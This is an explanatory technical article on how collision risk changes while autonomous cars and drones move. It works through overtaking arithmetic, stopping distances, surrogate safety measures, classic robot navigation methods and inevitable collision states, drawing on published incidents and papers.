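# Risk that changes during motion: why a safe choice can become unsafe for a moving vehicle or drone

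## Why a path that is clear now may not stay clear

Motion planning is the part of robotics that works out where a vehicle should go over the next few seconds, and how fast. Self-driving cars and autonomous drones do it continually, and most of the effort goes into avoiding collisions. Checking a route against the objects in the way at the moment of decision is comparatively easy, but the vehicle won't reach the far end until some seconds later. By then other objects may have moved into the route, the vehicle may have lost the room to change course, or the sensors may have picked up something they couldn't detect before. Many planners therefore forecast how the scene will change and use that forecast to judge a choice. The main questions are what advantages this has over judging the scene as it stands, and what drawbacks it has.

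Overtaking on a two-lane road shows the difficulty in simple arithmetic. A car drives at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and starts 20 m behind a slower car doing 20 m/s. It must finish 20 m ahead of the slower car, so it has to gain 40 m, and with a speed difference of 5 m/s that takes 8 s. During those 8 s it covers 200 m in the wrong lane. A third car is coming the other way, 500 m off when the manoeuvre begins. Treating the cars as points, and ignoring the time it takes to change lanes, the outcome depends on two speeds:

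| Oncoming car | Slower car | Time needed | Distance the overtaking and oncoming cars cover together | What remains of the 500 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s | 20 m/s | 8 s | 400 m | 100 m |
| 35 m/s | 20 m/s | 8 s | 480 m | 20 m |
| 25 m/s | speeds up to 22 m/s | 13.3 s | 667 m | nothing: collision |

If the slower car speeds up, the overtaking car and the oncoming car meet after 10 s. The overtaking car is then only 10 m ahead of the slower one, half the gap it needs to pull in.

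Planners work from the present scene, meaning the positions and speeds of everything the vehicle perceives at one instant. All three cases would look the same in a photograph taken at the start, but a good speed measurement would distinguish an oncoming car at 35 m/s from one at 25 m/s. No measurement at the start could show that the slower car is about to speed up, because its driver has not yet touched the accelerator.

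The two cars close at 60 m/s, so the 20 m margin is also only a third of a second, and the 100 m margin is 2 s. The design rules in the Texas Department of Transportation's *4.11 Sight Distance* assume at least 1 s between the passing car and the opposing one when the passing car returns to its lane. They also rely on a forecast that the slower car will hold a uniform speed 12 mph (5.4 m/s) below that of the passing car. On that basis, a 55 mph road needs 900 ft (274 m) of clear view for passing. That is less than the 400 m in the top row of the table because the rules also assume the driver can abandon the pass in its early part.

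### Trajectories, horizons and risk

A trajectory is a path with a time attached to every point, so a program can compare where the vehicle will be at a given moment with where other vehicles may be then. *RiskWorld* (Zeng, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a planner for automated driving, is based on the observation that a trajectory can be clear of everything in the current scene and still cross another road user's future path, as when a car in the next lane moves over. The planner compares twelve candidate trajectories, each made of six positions half a second apart.

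Those candidates reach 3 s ahead, a span called the planning horizon. This is short for overtaking. Three seconds into the manoeuvre above, the overtaking car is still behind the slower car, and the oncoming car is at least 320 m away in every row of the table. A planner with a 3 s horizon and no other check would find the start of the pass clear in all three cases, including the one that ends in a collision. The roboticist Thierry Fraichard argued in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (2007) that any finite horizon can miss a collision just beyond it, so a strict guarantee needs an infinite horizon, or at least one that lasts until the vehicle reaches a safe goal.

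In this field, risk combines the probability of a harmful event with its severity. Both can change while the vehicle moves. Even when a planner cannot prevent a collision, it may still have considerable influence over the impact speed.

### Other objects move

On a September night in 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi was travelling in the right lane of a Los Angeles street. An SUV coming the other way at high speed entered an intersection and crossed three lanes of traffic towards it. According to Waymo's report to the regulator, which appears in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, the taxi had begun to slow when the SUV hit it head-on and pushed it backward into a streetlight. The taxi's lane was clear until the SUV left its own. Braking could help only a little, because it removes only the taxi's share of the closing speed.

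An object in flight can make a drone's clear path unsafe. Mandaokar and Rinner (2026), in *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, threw balls at a four-rotor drone that carried a small radar. In some flights the drone was hovering, so it had no route to check, and its position was safe until someone threw a ball. It dodged in all 20 tethered indoor flights and all 39 free outdoor manoeuvres, with ball and drone closing at up to 14.6 m/s. At that speed, a 5 m gap closes in about a third of a second, roughly the time the drone needed just to move aside.

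### The vehicle's own options shrink

A safe choice can become unsafe even if only the vehicle moves. Fraichard's simplest case is a robot travelling along a line towards a fixed object. Braking at a constant deceleration *a* from speed *v* takes *v*/*a* seconds, and the average speed over that time is *v*/2, so the robot travels *v*²/(2*a*) before it stops. If it is still moving at speed *v* when it is closer to the object than that, it will hit the object, even though the position it has reached is empty.

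Adding the distance covered before the brakes come on gives the stopping distance:

stopping distance = *v* · *t* + *v*²/2*a*

where *t* is the reaction time. TxDOT uses 2.5 s for a human driver and a deceleration of 11.2 ft/s² (3.4 m/s²), which it says about 90% of drivers exceed. For the overtaking car at 25 m/s that gives 62 m of reaction and 92 m of braking, 154 m in all. Because the braking term grows with the square of speed, doubling the speed quadruples it.

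A multirotor drone slows down by tilting backward, so Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator* takes its deceleration, *a*, to be *g* · tan φ, where *g* is gravity (9.81 m/s²) and φ is the angle of tilt. The calculator follows a guide from the German civil aviation authority. A drone flying at 15 m/s with a reaction time of 1 s and a tilt of 30° travels 15 m before it starts to brake and about 20 m while braking, so it needs about 35 m to stop.

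Stopping reliably prevents a collision only with objects that stand still. If the object on Fraichard's line approaches at speed *w*, and the robot cannot leave the line, the robot has to stop and then reverse until it is backing away at *w*. The initial gap it needs becomes (*v* + *w*)²/2*a*, which is four times the braking distance when the two speeds are equal.

When a driver overtakes on the road, the options narrow quickly. Suppose the slower car speeds up to 22 m/s at the outset. In the first second or two, the overtaking car can easily brake and drop back. After 6 s, it is 2 m short of level with the slower car, and the oncoming car is 200 m away and 4 s from contact. Completing the pass would take another 7.3 s, so the overtaking car can only drop back, which now requires braking hard enough to open a gap behind the slower car within those 4 s.

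The drone example concerns a safety filter, a program that alters a drone's commanded acceleration whenever the command would bring it too close to an obstacle. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) varied how much acceleration the filter could use. With a limit of 0.5 m/s², no permitted acceleration met the safety conditions at 352 sampled instants, and the drone failed to avoid the obstacles. Raising the limit to 0.75 m/s² solved the problem. The failed flight also had the smallest tracking error of the series, because the drone never made the detour and so stayed closest to its intended route.

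### The information changes

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle without passengers was driving north at 17 mph past a queue of stopped cars near a school in Santa Monica, California. A nine-year-old got out of the fifth car in the queue and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The vehicle braked but struck her, and she reported minor injuries. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary statement by the US National Transportation Safety Board. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that the system detected her as soon as she began to emerge, and that braking cut the speed to under 6 mph before contact. If the company's speed figure is right, the collision carried less than an eighth of the energy of one at 17 mph, so braking reduced its severity, which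 is one of the two parts of risk.

The child's movement contributed to the risk here too, but the main problem was that the vehicle's sensors had no line of sight to her until she was almost in the lane.

In the drone example, the obstacle did not move during the flight. Amazon runs delivery drones from a site in Tolleson, Arizona, and its ground crews scanned the surroundings from rooftops twice a day, in the morning and around midday. According to the federal record for 1 October 2025, republished by the independent site NTSB Reports (2025), the crews found no obstruction at 06:58. A mobile crane had arrived at a nearby building site at 05:30, but its operator raised it only between 07:30 and 08:00, to about 197 ft, on a route that the drones flew at about 200 ft. A drone hit the crane at 09:49. While the strike was still being assessed, a second drone flew into the same crane, at about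 09:58 according to that aircraft's entry on NTSB Reports.

The morning scan was probably correct when the crews made it, but it was out of date an hour later, and the next one was not due until midday. No information from the first collision stopped the second drone, which was nine minutes behind. Amazon paused its flights in the area. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025) reported that the company announced the next day that flights would restart that Friday. Amazon told the trade site DroneDJ that it had added visual inspections for "moving obstructions such as cranes".

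### Perceiving, forecasting, planning and acting

Autonomous vehicles cope with changing risk by repeatedly updating their plans. Sensors and software build a picture of the present scene, and the system predicts where other objects will be. The planner selects a trajectory, and a controller turns it into steering, braking or rotor commands. When new measurements arrive, the planner computes a new trajectory, which is called replanning. Many systems replan several times a second, so the vehicle usually carries out only the first part of any plan.

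Costa, Cerrito and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Decision Making and Trajectory Planning in Automated Driving*, simulated such a loop on an overtaking problem much like the one above. Their planner covers the next 35 s and replans every 5 s, while a separate controller corrects the steering and speed every 0.2 s. As the car approaches a slow vehicle on a two-way road, that vehicle speeds up from 3 to 6 m/s and an oncoming car speeds up from 6 to 10 m/s. For each of these two vehicles, the forecast marks the whole stretch of road it could occupy if it braked or accelerated at up to 0.9 m/s², and the plan must avoid all of it. For a car travelling at 6 m/s, that stretch is already about 22 m long after 5 s.

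At first no pass was possible under those terms, so the car slowed to 8.6 m/s and waited, which meant some seconds of slow driving. At 30 s a pass became clear even in the worst case. The planner revised the pass at 35, 40 and 45 s, as new measurements narrowed the ranges and a second oncoming car approached, and by 55 s the car was back in its lane. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one scenario, and the simulated drivers kept to the same 0.9 m/s² that the forecast assumed. By TxDOT's figure, most real drivers brake at nearly four times that rate or more when they have to stop, and a car that did so would leave the range the planner had predicted for it.

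Replanning can correct for a wrong forecast only if the vehicle still has a good option when it replans. Faster computing is of limited help, because the vehicle also needs time to move. Mandaokar and Rinner's drone took about 14 ms to process a radar frame, a median of 61 ms to decide to dodge, and 330 ms to dodge. Halving the processing time would save 7 ms out of roughly 400.

*OmniRisk* (2026) shows that fast replanning may not be enough, using simulated drones flying among moving obstacles. With six obstacles, one of the planners it tested, FAPP, finished 95% of its replanning cycles within 17.6 ms and never missed a deadline. But when six obstacles approached at 10 m/s, it failed in most flights, with a confidence interval for its success rate of 3.2% to 18.8%. The *OmniRisk* planner took more than twice as long per cycle and missed 3% of its deadlines, but it succeeded in 84% of flights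 under the same conditions, so a safe path usually existed. The paper attributes FAPP's failures to its method, which keeps refining one trajectory and so has few alternatives when several threats converge. *OmniRisk* instead scores a set of candidate manoeuvres in every cycle.

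## Measuring danger from the present scene

Replanning many times a second helps only if the planner can distinguish dangerous situations from harmless ones. The simplest way is to calculate a number from the present scene, such as the seconds left before contact. Traffic engineers call such numbers surrogate safety measures and have used them since the 1970s to find dangerous junctions without waiting for crashes. Many cars and robots now calculate them while moving.

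### Distance, headway and time to collision

Distance is the easiest measure to take, but it leaves out speed. A gap of 20 m is generous in a car park and short on a motorway. Time headway corrects for this by dividing the gap by the speed of the vehicle behind:

time headway = gap / speed of the following vehicle

Headway is the time the follower needs to reach the leading vehicle's current position. According to *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of such measures, regulators in several countries base recommendations and fines on it. The overtaking car in the earlier example starts at 25 m/s, 20 m behind the slower one, so its headway is 0.8 s.

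Time to collision uses the difference between the two speeds:

time to collision = gap / (speed of follower − speed of leader)

For the same pair of cars, the time to collision is 20/5 = 4 s. If the follower is no faster than the leader, the gap never closes and the time to collision is infinite, but that doesn't always mean the follower is safe. If the overtaking car slowed to 20 m/s and stayed 20 m behind, its time to collision would be infinite, but its headway would be only 1 s, less than half the reaction time in TxDOT's design rules. If the leader then braked hard, the driver behind would probably hit it.

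A related measure is the deceleration needed to match speeds before the gap closes, which is (speed difference)²/(2 · gap). Here it is 25/40, or about 0.6 m/s², which is very gentle braking.

### Closest approach

Vehicles that cross at a junction, or drones that pass in the air, are rarely in line with each other. For them it is more useful to calculate how near they will come and when. Let **r** be the position of the other object relative to the vehicle, and **v** its velocity relative to the vehicle. If both keep their present speed and direction, their separation after *t* seconds is |**r** + **v***t*|. Its square is |**r**|² + 2*t*(**r**·**v**) + *t*²|**v**|², which is smallest when

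*t*\* = −**r**·**v** / |**v**|²

and the distance at that moment is

*d* = |**r** + **v***t*\*|

The product **r**·**v** is negative while the objects approach each other. Once they are moving apart, it is positive and *t*\* is negative, which means the closest moment has passed. Some drone planners give approaching and receding obstacles different risk fields.

Suppose a car is driving east at 10 m/s. A second car, 40 m further east and 30 m to the north, is driving south at 10 m/s. Then **r** = (40, 30) and **v** = (−10, −10), so *t*\* = 700/200 = 3.5 s and *d* is about 7.1 m, measured between the centres of the cars. They will miss each other, so the time to collision is infinite.

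### Post-encroachment time

If both cars hold their speed, the southbound car reaches the crossing point after 3 s and the eastbound car after 4 s. Post-encroachment time is the time between the first road user leaving the area where the paths cross and the second one entering it. If we treat the cars as points, it is 1 s here. If the eastbound driver instead brakes and arrives after 5 s, it is 2 s.

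Nobody can know which of those values is right until the second car arrives, and by then the encounter is over. Salah, Li and Wang (2026), in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, therefore recommend the measure for monitoring a junction. A run of low values could justify changing the next cycle of the traffic lights, but it comes too late to warn the people involved. A predicted version replaces the observed times with estimates based on present speeds. It is available early enough for a warning, but depends on the same assumption as time to collision.

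Post-encroachment time, measured after the event, is not very sensitive to measurement errors because it is calculated from only two clock times. Time to collision is more sensitive because it is the gap divided by the closing speed. If the gap is 20 m and the closing speed is 2 m/s, the time to collision is 10 s, but a speed error of up to 1 m/s either way can give anything from 6.7 s to 20 s. *HERMES* (2026), a paper on predicting conflicts at junctions with traffic lights, cites a comparison in which automatically extracted post-encroachment times were generally more robust than times to collision, though both were less reliable than values calculated from ground-truth trajectories.

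### A missed danger: the car that cuts in

All the measures available during an encounter assume that everyone carries on as they are. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s in an empty lane. In the next lane, 25 m ahead, another car is doing 20 m/s behind a slow lorry. Because the first car's lane is empty, its headway and time to collision are infinite. The formula for closest approach puts the two cars 3.5 m apart in 2.5 s. That distance is the width of a lane, so it would be the same for any car in the next lane. One second later, the other driver pulls into the first car's lane to pass the lorry.

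| Time | Gap | Time to collision | Braking needed from now on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s, still in the next lane | 25 m | infinite | 2.0 m/s², if it were about to pull out |
| 1 s, enters the lane | 15 m | 1.5 s | 3.3 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 10 m | 1.0 s | 5.0 m/s² |
| 2 s | 5 m | 0.5 s | 10 m/s² |

The last value is at or beyond what ordinary tyres can achieve on a dry road. So a system that takes a second to react to the car entering the lane would probably hit it, although gentle braking two seconds earlier would have avoided the collision.

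Manzour, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction*, simulated a similar case. Their reactive car, which responded to a neighbouring vehicle only once it was in the car's lane, began to brake 0.97 s before impact and crashed. With a program that predicted the lane change, the car responded about 3.5 s before the time of that crash and avoided it, either by braking or, on a wider road, by changing lanes. The reactive car's hardest braking before impact was 6.4 m/s², compared with 4.4 m/s² when the predictive car braked early and 0.6 m/s² when it changed lanes.

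The figures come from one representative run out of three for each strategy. The comparison also favours prediction, because a better reactive system would have measured the neighbour's sideways movement as it approached the lane marking. But the experiment does show that a forecast can be used with time to collision. The predictive car scored each lane by adding up 1/(time to collision) for the vehicles in it, and its advantage came from assigning the neighbour to the lane it was expected to enter.

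### A false alarm: oncoming traffic on a bend

Suppose a car is going round a right-hand bend at 20 m/s on a two-lane road, in a country that drives on the right. Its lane has a radius of 200 m. A tractor is coming the other way at 10 m/s in the outer lane, about 64 m away. The lane centres are 3.5 m apart. If both vehicles follow their lanes, they will pass safely in just over 2 s.

The closest-approach formula gives a different answer because it extends both velocities in a straight line. In 2.2 s the car travels 43 m, and a straight line of that length ends about 4.7 m outside the curve of its lane (43²/(2 · 200)), on the far side of the centre line. The tractor covers only 22 m, so its straight line ends just 1.2 m outside its own curve. The difference of 3.5 m is exactly the gap the vehicles would have when they pass, so the formula gives *d* = 0 and *t*\* = 2.2 s, a head-on collision.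 If both vehicles had the same speed, the errors would cancel and the formula would correctly give a near miss of about 3.5 m.

The simpler time to collision, which divides the gap ahead by the closing speed, can be wrong on this bend even when the vehicles' speeds are equal. If both are travelling at 20 m/s, the oncoming vehicle is at one moment directly ahead of the car and 38 m away, which gives a time to collision of less than 1 s. Two-dimensional measures can reduce such errors by tracking each vehicle's outline and heading and allowing for turning. Salah and colleagues cite work in which one-dimensional values differed from two-dimensional ones by roughly 20%, even for critical times below 1.5 s. But a measure that assumes a vehicle will keep turning is already a slightly better forecast, and it would still not account for a driver who is about to pull out.

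### Three criteria for safe motion

Robots have to turn such measurements into a choice of speed and direction. In the 2007 paper cited earlier, Fraichard proposed three criteria for judging whether a method for doing this can guarantee safety. A robot should:

1. consider its own dynamics, such as how quickly it can stop;
2. consider the future behaviour of the objects around it;
3. reason over an unlimited time horizon.

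He allowed exceptions for slow robots, which can ignore their dynamics, and for scenes where nothing else moves, in which a robot only needs to look ahead as far as its stopping time. He then applied the criteria to three methods running on robots in public places.

#### The nearness diagram

*Nearness Diagram (ND) Navigation* (Minguez and Montano, 2004) presents a method designed for cluttered rooms. The robot divides its surroundings into sectors of 2.5° and records how near the closest obstacle is in each. It marks a gap wherever this nearness changes by more than the robot's diameter between neighbouring sectors. It then looks for open regions between gaps and picks the one nearest the goal that it can fit through.

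It then checks for obstacles inside a security zone around its body. If they are on only one side of the chosen gap, it steers away from the closest one while heading for the gap. If they are on both sides, it centres itself between them. When the zone is empty, it drives straight to the goal if the goal is inside the region. If the goal is elsewhere, it follows the edge of a wide region or the middle of a narrow one. It travels at full speed until something enters the zone, then keeps its speed proportional to the remaining distance.

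The method worked well in the tests. The robot passed between obstacles with less than 10 cm to spare on each side. When a person blocked its way in one run, it waited about 19 s until the path was clear. It averaged between 0.10 and 0.25 m/s and took about 0.125 s for each calculation, so it moved only 1 to 3 cm between decisions.

The diagram contains positions but no speeds, so the method treats a person walking towards the robot as stationary. It therefore fails the second criterion, as Fraichard objected. It also fails the first because it neglects vehicle dynamics, which Minguez and Montano themselves list among its main limitations.

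#### The dynamic window

Fox, Burgard and Thrun (1997), in *The Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance*, started from what the robot can physically do. The method considers pairs of forward speed and turning rate, each of which would carry the robot along an arc. It keeps only the pairs that the motors can reach within a short interval, and these form the "window". Next it discards any pair that would leave the robot unable to stop before the nearest obstacle on the arc. For the forward speed, this means

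*v* ≤ √(2*as*)

where *a* is the robot's braking deceleration and *s* is the clear distance along the arc. From the remaining pairs, it picks the one with the best combined score for progress towards the goal, forward speed and clearance.

This meets the first criterion but fails the second, because the stopping test assumes that the obstacle will stay still. Suppose a robot can brake at 0.5 m/s² and has 1 m clear ahead. The formula allows it to travel at 1 m/s. If the obstacle is a person who keeps walking towards it at 1.4 m/s, they will collide in about 0.4 s even if the robot brakes immediately, and the robot will still be moving at nearly 0.8 m/s. *RUMOR* (2024), a paper on robot navigation among moving obstacles, links the same assumption to collisions in a later benchmark.

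#### The velocity obstacle

Fiorini and Shiller, in *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments using Velocity Obstacles*, brought the motion of other objects into the calculation. For a round robot and a round obstacle, the method works as follows:

1. Shrink the robot to a point and enlarge the obstacle by the robot's radius.
2. Draw the two lines from the point that just touch the enlarged obstacle. Any relative velocity that points between them leads to a collision, and together these velocities form the collision cone.
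3. Shift the cone by the obstacle's own velocity. It now contains every velocity of the robot that would end in a collision, and this set is the velocity obstacle.
4. Repeat this for each obstacle, and combine the results.
5. Work out which velocities the robot can reach in the next interval, and remove the forbidden ones.
6. Choose from what is left, for instance the fastest velocity towards the goal, and recalculate at regular intervals.

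A velocity is inside the cone, and so forbidden, when the objects are approaching and their distance at closest approach, *d*, is smaller than the sum of their radii. In one of the paper's examples, the robot and an obstacle each have a radius of 5 units. The formula gives *d* = 7.9 at the robot's initial velocity, so they would touch after about 3.8 s. The robot avoids this by changing its velocity to pass behind the obstacle.

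Fraichard accepted that this method meets the first two criteria, but only if objects hold their speed and direction, which the driver who cuts in would not do. He objected on the third criterion, because almost every velocity in a crowd eventually leads to a collision, so in practice planners ignore collisions beyond some time limit.

The limit can be dangerous. Suppose a robot and an object approach each other head-on at 10 m/s each, and the robot can accelerate or brake at 5 m/s². The robot needs a gap of 40 m to stop and back away in time, by the formula given earlier, (*v* + *w*)²/2*a*. With a limit of 1.5 s, the planner treats the robot's speed as safe until the gap is 30 m. By then, the robot is in an inevitable collision state, in which every manoeuvre still available ends in a collision.

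| Method | Own dynamics | Future behaviour of objects | Unlimited horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearness diagram | No | No, treats everything as stationary | No, does not look ahead in time |
| Dynamic window | Yes | No, treats everything as stationary | No, looks ahead only until it could stop |
| Velocity obstacle | Yes | Yes, if speed and direction stay constant | No, once a time limit applies |

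#### Why the robots rarely hit anyone

These methods had all run for long periods among the public. Robots using the dynamic window guided visitors around museums in Bonn and Washington, and an automated wheelchair using velocity obstacles drove through the concourse of Ulm's railway station. Fraichard knew of no noticeable collision problems. He admitted that his explanation was provocative. He thought collisions did not happen "because and only because people took care of the collision avoidance", and suggested that the robots might have hit someone if the people around them had been blind.

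Fraichard offered this as a conjecture and had no count of how often people stepped aside. It is plausible because the robots were slow enough for people to avoid easily. The museum robot Rhino reached at most 0.95 m/s in the dynamic-window experiments, which is below normal walking pace. Fraichard also pointed to automated forklifts and container carriers, which brake for unexpected objects without allowing for the objects' own movement, and noted that these vehicles do have collisions.

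### Where simple measures work well

Low speed is also the best argument for judging danger from the present scene. A robot moving at 0.25 m/s that brakes at 0.5 m/s² stops in about 6 cm, so little can change before it comes to rest. The calculations take little computing power, and Minguez and Montano ran theirs on a Pentium II processor. An engineer can also check by hand why a system braked at a time to collision of 1.2 s, which is much harder with a learned forecast. The calculations assume constant motion but otherwise use no model of other people's intentions that could be wrong.

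Forward collision warnings rely on such measures. *Context-Aware Target Classification with Hybrid Gaussian Process prediction* (2022) describes a typical algorithm, which compares the gap to the car ahead with a warning range about ten times a second:

warning range = braking range + (*v*₁ − *v*₂) · *t* + ½(*a*₁ − *a*₂) · *t*²

Here *v*₁ and *a*₁ are the speed and acceleration of the driver's own car, *v*₂ and *a*₂ are those of the car ahead, and *t* is the delay before the brakes take effect. At constant speeds of *v*₁ = 25 m/s and *v*₂ = 20 m/s, a delay of 1.5 s adds 7.5 m to the range.

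Setting the threshold is difficult. *Augmented Driver Behavior Models for High-Fidelity Simulation Study of Crash Detection Algorithms* (2022) tested several warning algorithms on simulated drivers who took 1.3 s to react. For an aggressive driver, the two algorithms that warned most often gave mostly false warnings, and according to the paper, such a driver would probably switch the system off. Warning later would reduce the false alarms, but a warning 1.5 s before impact would leave the driver only 0.2 s to brake after reacting. Automatic braking can wait longer because it does not need a person to react.

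Research on emergency manoeuvres still uses the same quantities. *Improvement of Collision Avoidance in Cut-In Maneuvers Using Time-to-Collision Metrics* (2025) uses time to collision to decide when a car should respond to a vehicle cutting in. A US federal rule, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), would require automatic emergency braking and forward collision warning on all new light vehicles by September 2029. But Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) report in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration have left carmakers unsure whether, and in what form, the rule will take effect.

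Measures based on the present scene are probably best suited to safety statistics, since a researcher with thousands of encounters can tolerate some errors in each. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) calculated the lowest two-dimensional time to collision in each lane change. It fell below 1 s in 16% of lane changes made after drivers came upon a crash, compared with 6% of other mandatory lane changes and 4% of discretionary ones. *AgentDrive* (2026), a benchmark for AI driving decisions, sets its thresholds at 1 s for a near miss and 0.5 s for an unsafe event. Salah and colleagues describe how statisticians also estimate how often crashes will happen, by fitting a curve to the most extreme near misses and extending it to zero. Researchers have done this with data from self-driving cars in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

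Testers also use present-scene measures to decide how hard a test should be. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) graded simulated cut-ins by the braking needed to avoid a crash, using 11,701 recorded cut-ins as a guide. A case counted as high-risk if it required harder braking than about 99% of human drivers had used. The open-source driving software Autoware.Universe avoided a collision in all 36 cut-in cases but over-reacted in 81% of them.

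## The point after which a collision cannot be avoided

In the cut-in example, the braking the car needed rose until its tyres could no longer provide it. If the tyres could provide at most 8 m/s² and the car had no room to swerve, its last chance to avoid a collision came after about 1.9 s, when the other car was still 6 m ahead. From then until the impact, the car was in an inevitable collision state.

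Fraichard and Hajime Asama developed the concept under that name in a 2004 paper. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2012) traces the idea to the "obstacle shadow" that Reif and Sharir described in 1985.

### What makes a collision inevitable

A vehicle's state includes its speed and heading as well as its position. Fraichard defines an inevitable collision state *s* as follows:

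for every control sequence *φ*, there is a time *t* at which *φ* has brought the vehicle from *s* into a collision

A control sequence is one possible series of steering, braking and motor commands from now on, within the vehicle's physical limits. The collision time *t* can differ between sequences, since accelerating may bring the collision sooner and braking may delay it. A collision is not inevitable from a given state if at least one sequence avoids collisions forever.

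A collision is inevitable when none of the available manoeuvres can avoid it, whereas in a risky state some still can. *The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) gives the example of a vehicle driving at 100 km/h towards a large wall 2 m away. Braking at 8 m/s², the vehicle would need 48 m to stop, while a parked car in the same place is safe.

LaValle maps all the states from which a point moving along a line cannot avoid hitting an obstacle. At zero speed, these are the positions the obstacle occupies. As speed rises, the region of unavoidable collision grows with the square of the speed, but only on the side from which the point is approaching. Once past the obstacle, the point is safe from it at any speed.

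In two dimensions a vehicle can swerve round a small obstacle, so the region where a collision is unavoidable is harder to work out. LaValle also imagines a small aircraft flying into a cave with a network of corridors. The aircraft may be bound to crash as soon as it enters, long before it reaches a wall. If so, an aircraft still outside is also bound to crash once it can no longer avoid the entrance.

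### Fixed and oncoming objects

When a fixed object is straight ahead, a collision becomes unavoidable once the vehicle is closer to it than its braking distance, *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is speed and *a* is deceleration. A vehicle moving at 15 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² takes 3 s and 22.5 m to stop.

If the object is approaching at speed *w*, it is easiest to work with the closing speed, which starts at *v* + *w*. Braking reduces it by *a* every second, and so does accelerating backwards after the stop. It reaches zero after (*v* + *w*)/*a* seconds, when the vehicle is backing away as fast as the object is coming. The average closing speed over that time is half the initial one, so the gap shrinks by

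(*v* + *w*)/2 · (*v* + *w*)/*a* = (*v* + *w*)²/2*a*

With both speeds at 15 m/s, the distance is 900/10 = 90 m. Tracking the vehicle and the object separately gives the same answer. The vehicle travels 22.5 m forward in 3 s and 22.5 m back in the next 3 s, so it ends where it began. In those 6 s the object covers 90 m.

Suppose the gap is only 80 m. The vehicle can still stop, but the object is then 12.5 m away. If the vehicle stays there, the object hits it 0.8 s later at 15 m/s. If it reverses as hard as it can, they collide 1 s after the stop, at a closing speed of 10 m/s. The collision was unavoidable from the start, but reversing cuts its energy by more than half compared with waiting.

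The same case shows how a planner with a short horizon can miss an unavoidable collision. With a gap of 80 m, the vehicle will hit the object within 4 s whatever it does. A planner that looks only 3 s ahead predicts no collision if the vehicle brakes, so it accepts the state. A horizon of 6 s would be enough here, because by then the vehicle has either matched the object's speed or hit it.

Fraichard's stricter demand for an unlimited horizon comes from cases where the delay before an unavoidable collision has no upper limit. If the vehicle can reverse at no more than 5 m/s and cannot leave the line, the object will always catch up. This can take 26 s with an initial gap of 300 m, and longer with a larger gap.

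### The last moment to abandon an overtaking manoeuvre

The overtaking example from the beginning combines both kinds of trouble. In the less favourable case for both other cars, the oncoming car travels at 35 m/s and the slower car has already sped up to 22 m/s when the pass begins. The overtaking car, at 25 m/s, gains only 3 m on the slower car every second and would meet the oncoming car after 8.3 s, long before it could finish the pass. It can avoid a collision only by braking and returning to its place 20 m behind the slower car.

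Suppose it starts to brake at 4 m/s² after *s* seconds, and nobody else gives way. By then it has gained 3*s* metres on the slower car. After another *τ* seconds its total gain is 3*s* + 3*τ* − 2*τ*², and it is back in its place when that equals zero:

*τ* = (3 + √(9 + 24*s*))/4

Over the whole *s* + *τ* seconds, the two approaching cars together would cover 60 m every second if neither slowed down. Braking takes 2*τ*² off that. They avoid each other if

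60(*s* + *τ*) − 2*τ*² < 500

If the car brakes after 5.1 s, *τ* is 3.6 s and the left side is 497 m, so the car gets back into its lane with 3 m to spare. If it brakes after 5.2 s, the left side is 504 m and the cars collide. The limit is just above 5.1 s, when the oncoming car is still about 190 m away and the overtaking car has not yet drawn level with the car it is trying to pass.

At that moment the time to collision is 3.2 s. The planner with a 3 s horizon would not detect the collision until 5.3 s into the manoeuvre, about 0.2 s too late to fall back. A warning system that triggers at a time to collision of 1.5 s would do so 1.7 s too late.

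Changing one assumption at a time moves the limit:

| Change to the example | Last moment to act |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1 s |
| The oncoming car does 25 m/s | 6.6 s |
| The oncoming driver also brakes at 4 m/s², from the same moment | 5.5 s |
| The overtaking car brakes at 7 m/s² | 6.0 s |
| It brakes at 3.4 m/s², the deceleration in TxDOT's design rules | 4.8 s |
| It pulls in 10 m behind the slower car | 5.8 s |
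| It needs 1 s to react before braking | 4.1 s |

The calculation treats the cars as points and lets the overtaking car change lanes instantly, so a real driver would have to act earlier. The collision is inevitable after 5.1 s only if the driver is limited to the manoeuvres that the calculation allows. A real driver might still escape onto the verge.

A collision is also inevitable only for a given forecast of how the other vehicles will move. If the slower car holds 20 m/s, the pass succeeds, even with the oncoming car at 35 m/s. If the slower car suddenly speeds up to 22 m/s during the pass, the outcome depends on when it does so. Up to about 4.7 s, the overtaking car can still fall back by braking at once, and after 7.5 s it has gained enough to finish. For almost three seconds in between, it can do neither. A planner that assumes the slower car will hold its speed would classify those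 seconds as safe, while one that predicts the acceleration would classify them as an inevitable collision state.

### How much of the future a planner can know

Fraichard's 2007 argument assumes a complete model of the surroundings, including how everything in them will move, which no vehicle on a public road has. LaValle wrote that there was no practical way to determine accurately whether a state lies in the region of inevitable collision. Fraichard pointed to an algorithm that does this for a car-like vehicle among moving objects, but it also needs their future motion.

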